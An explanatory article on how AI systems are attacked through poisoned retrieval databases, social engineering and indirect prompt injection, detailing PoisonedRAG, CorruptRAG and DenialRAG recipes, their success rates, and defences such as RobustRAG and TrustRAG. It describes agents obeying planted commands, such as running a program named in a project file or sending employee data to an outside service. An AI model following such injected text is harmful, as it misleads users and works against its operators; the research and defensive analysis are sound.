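# How AI systems are attacked through tampered retrieval databases, social engineering and control overrides

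## How outside text reaches an AI system and why it can mislead one

Attackers can try to make a language model give false answers, disclose information or take harmful actions by controlling some of the text it reads. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies now connect these models to document collections, public chat windows and tools that send email, run code or operate devices. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. Each connection lets in text from people whom neither the user nor the operator has vetted. An outsider can plant a false document where the system will look it up, persuade the model to do something it should refuse, or replace the instructions its owner gave it. The outsider needs only some influence over the model's input, not control of the computer that runs it.

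### One request, one sequence of text

An employee might ask the company's assistant for the hotel limit on trips to Berlin and then tell it to book a room. Before the model responds, the software around it gathers text. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or operator, such as to book only through the company's travel site. The employee's request follows. The software then adds passages found by searching the travel policy, along with any notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions (its persistent memory). When the model calls a tool, such as a hotel search, the software appends the result and runs the model again.

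Commercial assistants draw on a wide range of material. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, customer records, the web and anything the user attaches. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides an agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result, and reflection. Agents repeat this cycle many times. Text that enters at one stage can remain in the model's context at later ones, so a web page the agent opened early can affect which tool it picks much later.

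All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. In the message format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, each message has a header that names one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and reserved tokens mark where the header and the message begin and end. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence contains the system message, the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's call to a weather function and the function's reply, 20 degrees and sunny. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritize the five roles in the order given in the list of roles above, with tool output last, but it learns this ranking in training and the format does not enforce it.

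### How retrieval chooses the passages

The system finds the travel policy through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which it looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. It searches a collection called the knowledge database, which can be anything from a company's files to the open web. A component called the retriever scores the texts and returns the best few.

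Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the standard procedure. The database D holds texts T₁ to T_d. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings receive similar vectors. A second encoder, or sometimes the same one, does this for the question Q. The retriever then gives every text a score:

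S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the two encoders, and Sim measures how alike two vectors are. A common choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. As an invented example with vectors of only two numbers, suppose the question about Berlin hotels becomes (0.8, 0.6), the travel policy (0.6, 0.8) and the canteen menu (−0.6, 0.8). The policy then scores 0.96 and the menu 0. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores, written E(Q; D), and the model answers from the question and those k texts together. A text may have to outscore millions of others to be retrieved, since one of the databases that Zou and colleagues used held 2,681,468 texts.

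Microsoft describes a similar mechanism in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. An index stores vectors for an organisation's files and mail, and Copilot adds what it finds there to the user's prompt before sending the prompt to the model. A search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also matches related words such as "elated" or "amazed". Copilot returns only material that the user already has permission to open, which limits leaks between colleagues. This restriction doesn't screen the content itself, which can include email from strangers.

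The scoring formula does not account for who wrote a text or whether it is true. A forged note about hotel limits in Berlin covers the same topic as the genuine policy, so it can score as high or higher. Such a note is a poisoned text, which an attacker places in a knowledge database or memory so that the system will retrieve it and be misled. A poisoned text changes only what the system looks up and leaves the model and the retriever unchanged, whereas poisoned training data changes the model itself.

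### Why there is no hard boundary between instruction and data

Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and engineers found a way to prevent it. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it, and the attacker may be able to read or alter every record. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

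In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score each CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that line as though the recruiter had written it. Programmers can keep commands and stored values apart in a database because the engine handles them differently, but a language model processes all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. Developers can train models to prefer the real instructions, mark which parts of the input are data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and considers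 it very possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem.

That is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a proof, but the industry does not dispute it. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. When the model processes text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than the stranger has. The NCSC's later guidance on agents similarly advises never giving an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

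*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that role labels cannot supply the missing boundary, because the labels are themselves tokens that an attacker can imitate. Software can block the crudest imitation by inserting the genuine labels itself and preventing outsiders from producing them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that most of the problem remains even with this protection.

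Ye and colleagues took identical passages of web text, wrapped them in each of the five role tags, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave four models real user messages labelled as tool output. The classifier still put the probability that these were user text at 76–88%, and that they were tool output at no more than 20%. Text that sounded like a user's therefore registered inside the model as user text even when labelled as tool output. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the command constant and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% in the group where it registered most.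 The wording may also have influenced the models in other ways, although the relation held when the researchers controlled for the role that the wording claimed. The four models whose internal activity they measured had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the point into a theorem. A model assigns each token a vector without regard to its author, so the word "should" has the same initial vector in a system prompt and in a hostile email. Suppose that an ideal guesser sees only a vector inside the model and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its error rate is

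P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Any overlap therefore means some error. For the initial vectors the overlap is obvious. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken position and context into account, Pant and colleagues assume it instead of deriving it, and those are the layers that matter for a decision. Their other main argument is that training on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee the same decision for every possible encoding of the same request.

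Even if one accepts the whole proof, it rules out only a guarantee, so a low failure rate is still possible. It also applies only to designs in which trusted and untrusted text share one path through the model. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that process the two separately and systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the designs now in common use, delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth having but are not a hard security boundary.

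### Three attacks on the same assistant

Suppose the company's real hotel limit in Berlin is 150 euros, and someone who can edit the staff wiki adds a passage listing it as 400. When the employee asks about the limit, the retriever finds the passage and the model repeats the false figure. The passage is false but contains no instructions for the model. Zou and colleagues illustrate the same kind of falsehood with a target answer that names Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.

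The second attack, social engineering, takes place in conversation. The attacker uses a false identity, false authority, urgency, flattery or a plausible story to get the model to do something it should refuse. For example, a stranger opens the assistant's chat window, claims to be from the IT department, mentions an urgent problem and asks for a colleague's itinerary. The model can read the claim but has no badge or voice to check it against.

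In the third, the assistant opens a hotel's web page while making the booking, and the page contains hidden instructions to forward the employee's mail. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or email. A successful injection causes a control override, in which an outsider replaces the instructions, task, tool choice or device actions set by the operator or user. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user asking a coding assistant to set up a software project. The project's introductory file includes an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program, and the assistant follows it.

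| Attack | What the attacker needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| False fact in a document | Write access to something that the retriever searches, such as a wiki, a shared folder or a public website | The model gives the attacker's chosen answer to a target question |
| False identity in a conversation | A channel on which the assistant replies | The model discloses or does something that it should have refused |
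| Command that replaces the task | Content that the agent will read while working, and a tool worth misusing | The agent carries out the attacker's action |

These requirements are modest. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the database nor query the model, and Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the attacks in their survey succeed without access to a model's internals. For attacks on agents, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) distinguishes the "source", a way to influence the system, from the "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An agent that reads hostile mail but cannot send anything out has a source and lacks the obvious sink. The false hotel limit works without a tool because the employee acts on it.

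In practice the three attacks overlap. A poisoned text may contain a command as well as a false fact, and a command may look like an ordinary request from a colleague. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. It listed plausible chores and claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to an external service. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. The email was an indirect prompt injection, but it relied on false authority, as the stranger in the chat window does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection in general as a type of social engineering. It is still helpful to reserve "social engineering" for attacks made in conversation, because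 a person in a conversation can respond to a refusal by trying another story, while the writer of a web page or email usually has to succeed with a fixed text.

The overlap also affects detection. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. OpenAI says such filters usually miss attacks as well developed as the restructuring email, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie. The forged hotel limit contains no instruction for a filter to find.

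### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted questions, in which the attacker gets the intended result. For poisoned databases, Zou and colleagues choose M questions and a false answer Rᵢ for each, and compute

attack success rate = (1/M) × (number of questions i for which the system answers Rᵢ)

Studies of conversations and agents generally count attempts instead. Shahriar and colleagues note that the field has few other measures that work across studies, but this one also needs careful interpretation. A 90% rate over targeted questions measures how many topics an attacker can corrupt, while OpenAI's 50% measures how often one email worked with one user request. Attackers can also try more than once. If three such emails each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time.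 The rate also doesn't measure severity, since a wrong hotel limit and a stolen mailbox each count as one success.

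## The PoisonedRAG experiment, which planted false passages in a knowledge database

The forged hotel limit works only if the retriever picks it and the model repeats it. Zou and colleagues built a general attack, PoisonedRAG, around these two requirements. They planted five short false passages per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, and the system gave the wrong answer they had chosen for 97% of the questions. Later experiments showed that this set-up favoured the attacker, because the planted passages crowded out almost everything else from the retriever's results. They also showed that a single passage can work nearly as well if it gives the model a reason to reject the true answer.

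### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add N texts per target question to the knowledge database. They cannot read the database or query the model, so they cannot test the attack on the real system beforehand.

Zou and colleagues tested two versions of this attacker. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever either. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when the operator uses a public one, such as the default in NVIDIA's ChatRTX.

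Public sources are often easy to edit. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

### Two conditions and a text in two parts

Suppose the attacker adds a set of texts Γ, so that the system now searches D ∪ Γ, the original database plus the additions. Take one target question Q, with the false answer R, and one planted text P. If the retriever leaves P out of its top k texts, P cannot affect the answer. This gives the retrieval condition:

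P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

The model must also produce the false answer when it reads P. Zou and colleagues state this generation condition for P on its own, with no other passage in view:

LLM(Q, P) = R

PoisonedRAG argues that a text which misleads the model by itself is also likely to mislead it when retrieved alongside other texts. The paper calls both conditions necessary, but the generation condition is a convenient approximation. It leaves out competition from genuine passages, which mattered a great deal in later work.

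It is easy to write a text that meets one condition and fails the other. A copy of the question should score very high with the retriever, but it contains no answer. A convincing false story contains the answer, but may resemble the question less than the genuine texts do. Zou and colleagues therefore build the text from two parts joined end to end:

P = S + I

I is the false story, which serves the generation condition. S is a short opening, which serves the retrieval condition without weakening the story.

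In the Tim Cook example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a language model writes the text I, a story of about 30 words in which Cook leaves Apple in 2024 to run OpenAI. The attacker gives this story to a language model as its only source and asks the question. If the model doesn't answer "Tim Cook", the attacker requests another version. Getting a story that worked took 1.62 attempts on average for the Natural Questions collection. The attacker can run this check on any model, and in the main experiment GPT-4 wrote stories that misled PaLM 2, a different company's model.

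For S, the black-box attacker simply uses the question itself. It pulls the passage's vector towards that of the question, and because a question makes no claim, it doesn't contradict the story. With a copy of the retriever, the white-box attacker can instead adjust S word by word to maximise the similarity score:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ + I))

This takes about 26 seconds per text and leaves S looking like a jumble of words.

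### What the experiment found

Zou and colleagues used three standard question sets, each with its own knowledge database. The databases contain 2,681,468 texts for Natural Questions and 5,233,329 for HotpotQA, both from Wikipedia, and 8,841,823 for MS-MARCO, from web pages. The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set. They used GPT-4 to generate a false answer to each question and checked by hand that it differed from the true one. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five passages to the model. Before the attack, the system answered 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO.

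With PaLM 2, the black-box attacker's success rates on targeted questions were 97%, 99% and 91% across the three datasets. Across all eight models in the study, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Knowing the retriever brought no clear benefit, since the white-box rates with PaLM 2 were 97%, 94% and 90%. An operator therefore gains little by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

A bigger database doesn't give much protection either. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a copy of Wikipedia divided into 21,015,324 texts and still succeeded on 94–100% of questions. A planted text only has to outscore the best few genuine texts on its own subject, however many irrelevant texts the database contains.

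The black-box attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions it had not targeted, and the retriever returned a planted text for only 0.3% of them. An operator who tests the system with a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

The researchers tested whether both conditions matter by planting the same amount of other kinds of text. The table gives the share of retrieved passages that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

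| What the attacker planted | Natural Questions: planted share | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: planted share | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Random characters tuned to attract the retriever | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Random characters tuned to force the answer | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| The false story alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
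| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| The question followed by the false story | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Planted text that contained only the question filled every place in the model's context, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Retrieval is therefore not enough without a false claim in the text. The 3% is a useful baseline for how often the system gives that answer when nothing in the planted text suggests it. The characters tuned to force an answer failed because the retriever never returned them.

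When the poisoned texts contained only the false story, they made up fewer than half of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, and the attack's success rate dropped to 69%. On HotpotQA, the retriever selected the story without the other part, and the attack succeeded every time. So a poisoned text has to meet both conditions, but it doesn't always need two parts to do so. Someone who writes a false page that stays close to its subject may meet the retrieval condition without knowing anything about retrievers.

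The planted instruction's 62% doesn't show that false facts mislead models more reliably than commands do, because the retriever also returned the instruction less often than the full attack's texts. When later researchers planted one text of each kind, the instruction did better than the false facts on most of the models they tried.

### Five planted passages for five places

On Natural Questions, the attacker had planted 96% of the passages the model read, an average of 4.8 out of five. In most cases the model had no genuine evidence. A model that faithfully reports its sources will then give the wrong answer, so we can't learn much from the 97% figure about whether a model can judge between conflicting sources.

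Zou and colleagues give some evidence on that question in an appendix, where they fixed the number of planted texts among the five passages. On Natural Questions, one planted text among four genuine ones misled PaLM 2 48% of the time, which is a serious weakness but far below 97%. Two planted texts succeeded 76% of the time, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. The other two collections gave similar figures. In another test, the retriever returned 50 passages, about five of them planted, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

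Even when no attack is under way, a system can retrieve passages that don't help answer the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by asking GPT-4o-mini how many of the top five passages were relevant to each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three were. An attacker who plants five texts can therefore easily outnumber the passages that support the correct answer, but getting all five into the database takes more work and makes discovery more likely.

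The scoring method also slightly favours the attacker, because it counts a response as a success if the false answer appears anywhere in it. For example, it counted a response in which GPT-4 wrote that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and that the real composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions responses by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, though its rate against PaLM 2 rose from 97% to 98%. The error is small here, but it grows when the planted text leads the model to discuss both answers.

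The experiment tested PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, which all date from 2023 or earlier, so its results alone don't show how current systems behave.

### One passage that discredits the truth

Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Black-box PoisonedRAG then succeeded on only 52–69% of Natural Questions targets across four OpenAI models, even though the retriever returned the planted text for 99% of the questions. The planted text had met the generation condition as Zou and colleagues defined it, but the models now received it alongside four genuine passages, which often outweighed it.

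One failed attack in PoisonedRAG suggests that a poisoned text is less likely to work if it includes the true answer. The researchers wanted the system to call the CH₃COO⁻ ion "sulfate", but the planted story mentioned that people normally call it acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

Zhang and colleagues designed the CorruptRAG attack to include the true answer in the planted text. The text still begins with the question, but it then attributes the true answer to outdated sources and presents the false one as the latest information. The genuine passages in the context still support the true answer, but the model now has a reason to discount them, so their agreement with one another carries little weight. Sources do go out of date, and one purpose of RAG is to supply newer information than the model learned in training, so preferring the newer claim is usually sensible.

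With one planted text per question, CorruptRAG succeeded on 85–97% of Natural Questions targets, depending on the model and the version of the attack. One version follows a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as fluent prose. The two performed about equally well. The success rate stayed roughly constant as the number of retrieved passages rose from five to 30.

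The attacker needs to know the true answer, which PoisonedRAG did not strictly require. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker can get it by asking the system the question beforehand. This seems to conflict with their assumption that the attacker can't query the model, but the attacker could look up the answer to most factual questions. Needing the true answer would be an obstacle if the fact were private, such as a figure that appears only in a company's internal files.

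*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) extended this attack. Its planted document has at most 100 words, names the true answer and explains how people supposedly came to believe it by mistake. For example, season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes. The document gives 24 and attributes the figure of 23 to older summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. The explanation is invented, but it resembles a correction that a careful encyclopedia editor might make.

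The researchers removed or changed one element of the document at a time and tested each variant on four models. With the full text, the average success rate over the three question collections was 75%. It fell to 58% without the denial, to 67% when the text disputed the usual answer without naming it, and to 63% when the denial came in the last sentence. The explicit denial therefore made the attack considerably more effective, but a plain false claim still worked more than half the time.

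Adding genuine passages did little to weaken the document's effect. When the researchers placed it among 19 genuine passages, the attack succeeded on 93% of questions with Mistral-7B and 83% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both are small models, and larger ones may give more weight to the majority. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a model simply counts how many passages support each answer.

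### How eight models compared

Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran five single-document attacks against eight language models. The attacks were DenialRAG, the fluent version of CorruptRAG, PoisonedRAG cut to one text, a plain planted instruction, and AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented expert or institutional citations. They used 100 questions from each of the same three collections and kept only those that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table averages their published success rates over the three collections.

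| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
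| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash resisted the attacks best. No attack had an average success rate above about 52% against either of them, whereas the most effective attack on each of the other six models averaged between 79% and 94%. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 followed a plain planted instruction in 94% of cases, about twice as often as the older GPT-4o. With GPT-5.5, that rate fell to 55% and DenialRAG's success rate fell to 40%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded 79% of the time.

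Zhurekbay and colleagues divide the models into a cheaper group, the first four in the table, and a frontier group, the last four. DenialRAG's average success rate fell from 83.5% in the cheaper group to 53.2% in the frontier group, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. They suggest that a stronger model can check a flat denial against what it learned in training, but has more trouble checking a claim that the facts have changed, because its own knowledge might be out of date. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it fits GPT-4o's results poorly, since CorruptRAG did slightly worse than DenialRAG on that model.

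The exact success rates depend heavily on the set-up. For CorruptRAG against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues reported 85% and Zhurekbay and colleagues 44%, although both studies planted a single text and retrieved five passages with the same kind of retriever. The later study left out questions that the system already couldn't answer, which probably explains part of the gap. It is therefore safer to compare results within one study than between studies.

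An attacker who can't query the system can't find out which of these texts works best against the system's model. This offers only limited protection, because many companies publicly name the model they use, and CorruptRAG averaged at least 46% against every model in the table.

### Systems that search and compare more widely

The experiments so far mostly used the simplest design, in which the system searches once and the model answers from the results. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four system designs, all running on GPT-5-mini and answering the same 921 Natural Questions queries, with one planted document per query. He chose queries for which the ordinary search returned at least one passage containing the correct answer in its top ten results, so that each system had access to both the correct answer and the false one.

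The first system was ordinary RAG with ten passages. The other three worked as follows:

- An agentic system let the model decide what to search for, search again with different wording and open individual documents before answering.
- MADAM-RAG gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies debated their answers over several rounds, and another call to the model drew up the final answer.
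- A recursive language model received every passage from all the articles that a broad search had touched, typically about 2,600 passages. It wrote small programs to sort through them and called itself on selected portions.

Korn counted an attack as successful only when the response gave the false answer and not the true one. The table covers queries that each system answered correctly before the attack. The last column is for a plain false passage, with no retrieval trick and no claim about outdated sources. It counts only the queries for which this passage reached the model.

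| System | Correct before attack | CorruptRAG success | Plain false passage success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Changing the system's design therefore made attacks much less successful, even without a dedicated defence. The agentic system cut CorruptRAG's success rate by 38 percentage points and the recursive model cut it by more than 57, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Zou and colleagues had found a smaller drop for PoisonedRAG, whose success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 72% against an agent that could search several times.

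The plain false passage is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary mistakes, such as an old policy left on the company wiki. The agentic system handled these fairly well, perhaps because a second search often finds passages that support the truth. It did much worse when the planted text called the correct passages outdated. Korn found wording typical of that claim in 63% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. Such answers also give users a false reason to distrust the correct one.

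Korn then split CorruptRAG's advantage over the plain passage into two parts, which correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions. On queries where both kinds of text reached the model, any difference in success must come from the wording. He attributed the rest of the gap to retrieval, because the retriever returned CorruptRAG's text nearly every time and the plain passage only about 61.5% of the time in the three systems that used a standard search. For ordinary RAG, the gap was

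50.2 points = 18.0 (retrieval) + 32.2 (wording)

For the agentic system, retrieval accounted for 4.3 points of CorruptRAG's advantage over a plain falsehood, and wording accounted for 30.2. For the recursive model, the figures were 0.2 and 8.2. In these three systems, the main problem was how the model used the false text after retrieving it. Better filtering of search results would help ordinary RAG somewhat, but would leave most of CorruptRAG's advantage in place.

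MADAM-RAG was the exception, since CorruptRAG's wording gave no measurable advantage against it. The debate may remove the persuasive language before the final answer. However, Korn's figures are weak evidence about debate as a method, because his reconstruction gave no definite answer to 41.4% of queries even with no attack, and he notes that it differs from the original and performs well below it.

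The recursive model's rate may be low because it compares sources more carefully, or simply because one false passage counts for less among 2,600 than among ten. Korn could not separate these effects, because about 90% of the larger collections would not fit into GPT-5-mini's context at once. The recursive model is also slow, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds, against 11.0 for the agentic system and 6.4 for ordinary RAG. The agentic system therefore looks more practical for most companies, even though CorruptRAG still misled it on more than two queries in five.

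None of the systems warned users reliably. Korn used a language model to classify the responses and corrected for its tendency to overcount warnings. He estimated that, under attack, ordinary RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the conflicting source in 3–4% of cases, the recursive model in about 6% and the agentic system in 7–8%.

All of these figures come from one model and one collection of short factual questions, and the attacker used the same document against every design. Korn did not try an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and tailors the document to it, for example by writing it to win a debate among copies of a model. He expects that a tailored document could succeed more often.

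## RobustRAG and other defences for poisoned databases

Besides changing a system's overall design, as Korn did, researchers have built defences specifically for poisoned databases. Most act between retrieval and the final answer. They count how many passages support an answer, remove suspicious passages, look for signs of poisoning inside the model, or restrict what the answering model can read. Several work well when there is one planted passage among genuine ones, but most do much worse, or return no answer, when most of the retrieved passages are planted. Two audits from October 2026 also found that common tests of these defences miss some of their failures.

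### How RobustRAG counts votes

Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). In an ordinary RAG system the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one of them can change how it treats the rest. RobustRAG separates them. Its keyword version works as follows:

1. The retriever returns its best k passages as usual.
2. The model answers the question k times, each time from a single passage. If the passage doesn't contain an answer, the model should say that it doesn't know.
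3. Software extracts the keywords from these answers and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The software discards keywords with too few votes, and the model writes the final answer from those that remain.

A planted passage can therefore affect only one of the k separate answers. A text like CorruptRAG's, which calls the true answer outdated, should also be much less effective, because the model doesn't read it next to the passages the attacker wants to discredit.

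Suppose that b of the retrieved passages are poisoned, that g genuine passages lead the model to the true answer, and that an answer needs at least t votes. If no genuine passage happens to support the false answer, the vote keeps the true answer and discards the false one whenever

b < t ≤ g

This is a simplified form of the reasoning behind RobustRAG's guarantee, which covers attacks that place no more than a fixed number of poisoned passages among those retrieved. Each poisoned passage has one vote however it is worded, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence. It applies only to questions whose answers have enough support from genuine passages, and it can't help when those passages are wrong.

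In the Berlin hotel example, the true limit is 150 euros and the planted one is 400. The retriever returns ten passages, two of them poisoned. Five of the eight genuine passages give the limit and the other three don't mention it. If an answer needs at least three votes, 150 is accepted with five votes, while 400 is rejected because it has only two. If only two genuine passages gave the limit, both figures would be rejected and the employee would get no answer. This could happen often, given how few relevant passages Zhang and colleagues found among the top five.

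Suppose the retriever returns five passages and four are poisoned. The false figure, 400, gets four votes and the true one gets at most one. A threshold of three returns 400, a threshold of one lets both figures through, and a threshold of five rejects both. No threshold keeps only the true figure. PoisonedRAG creates this situation on Natural Questions, where its texts filled nearly every place in the retrieved results.

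Tests of a similar system broadly fit this arithmetic. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, adapted RobustRAG's keyword version and ran it on PoisonedRAG's texts, with Llama-3-8B answering from five passages. A second language model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer. On Natural Questions, the vote cut endorsements from 42 to 20 out of 100 with one planted text per question, but only from 59 to 47 with five.

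On HotpotQA, the vote made almost no difference even with only one planted text. There were 34 endorsements with the vote and 35 without any defence. HotpotQA questions often require facts from two documents, and a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine them. That probably explains part of the result, though the adaptation may also perform differently from the original.

The vote also loses some correct answers when there is no attack. Of 92 clean Natural Questions responses that the judge had marked correct without the defence, it marked 56 as still correct with the defence and 17 as no longer correct, and gave no clear verdict on the other 19. The defence needs about one model call per passage plus a final one, or six calls instead of one when the system retrieves five passages.

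### Filters that remove suspicious passages

TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checks retrieved passages in two stages. The first stage groups the passages by similarity and removes suspiciously tight groups. An attacker who writes five texts to support the same false answer tends to produce near-copies, so their vectors lie close together. In the second stage, the model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any conflict.

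Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran TrustRAG's published first-stage code on PoisonedRAG's own texts. Given five planted and five genuine passages per question, the filter removed 99.6% of the planted ones and 12.2% of the genuine ones. But a real system would pass on only the five highest-scoring passages. For 86 of the 100 questions these were all planted, and on 84 questions the filter left the model with no passages, which blocked the attacker's claim but also deprived the user of the benefit of the database.

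A single planted text can't be detected by its similarity to other planted texts. In a test in *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), TrustRAG barely reduced the attack success rate, from 27.5% to 26.0%. It did much better in Dahal and Xiong's test with one planted text, cutting endorsements from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions. Their version included the second stage, which can reject a lone falsehood that contradicts the model's own knowledge. But the two teams also used different attacks and models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to that stage alone. The second stage would be of little use for a company's hotel limit, which the model can't have learned in training.

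RAGDefender (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) groups passages by their vectors and shared vocabulary. In Kumar and Sahaym's test with ten passages, its published code removed 88.4% of the planted passages and 5.2% of the genuine ones. FilterRAG (Edemacu and colleagues, 2025) scores passages for signs of poisoning. Its evaluation used 100 questions per dataset and PoisonedRAG's texts, but Kumar and Sahaym found no false-positive rate (the share of genuine passages wrongly removed) in it.

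These filters add little delay compared with extra model calls. On a desktop processor, TrustRAG's first stage took 125 milliseconds per question and RAGDefender took 19 milliseconds. A filter that checks every pair of passages for contradictions took about 7.3 seconds.

Filters for injected commands don't solve this problem. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to detect instructions that conflict with the user's request. It caught 99.4% of attacks in a test set from the same generator as its training data, but only two of 300 PoisonedRAG passages. Before this training it had caught 14.3% of those passages, so learning to recognise commands apparently made it worse at noticing false facts. A company worried about both injected commands and false facts needs a separate check for each.

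### Signs of poisoning inside the model

RevPRAG (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to detect answers based on poisoned texts. The classifier looks for patterns in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Because it doesn't examine the retrieved passages themselves, it can raise an alarm even when they look normal. It needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models usually don't give customers. RevPRAG's evaluation covered 1,500 questions and reported both detection and false-alarm rates, which most evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey did not.

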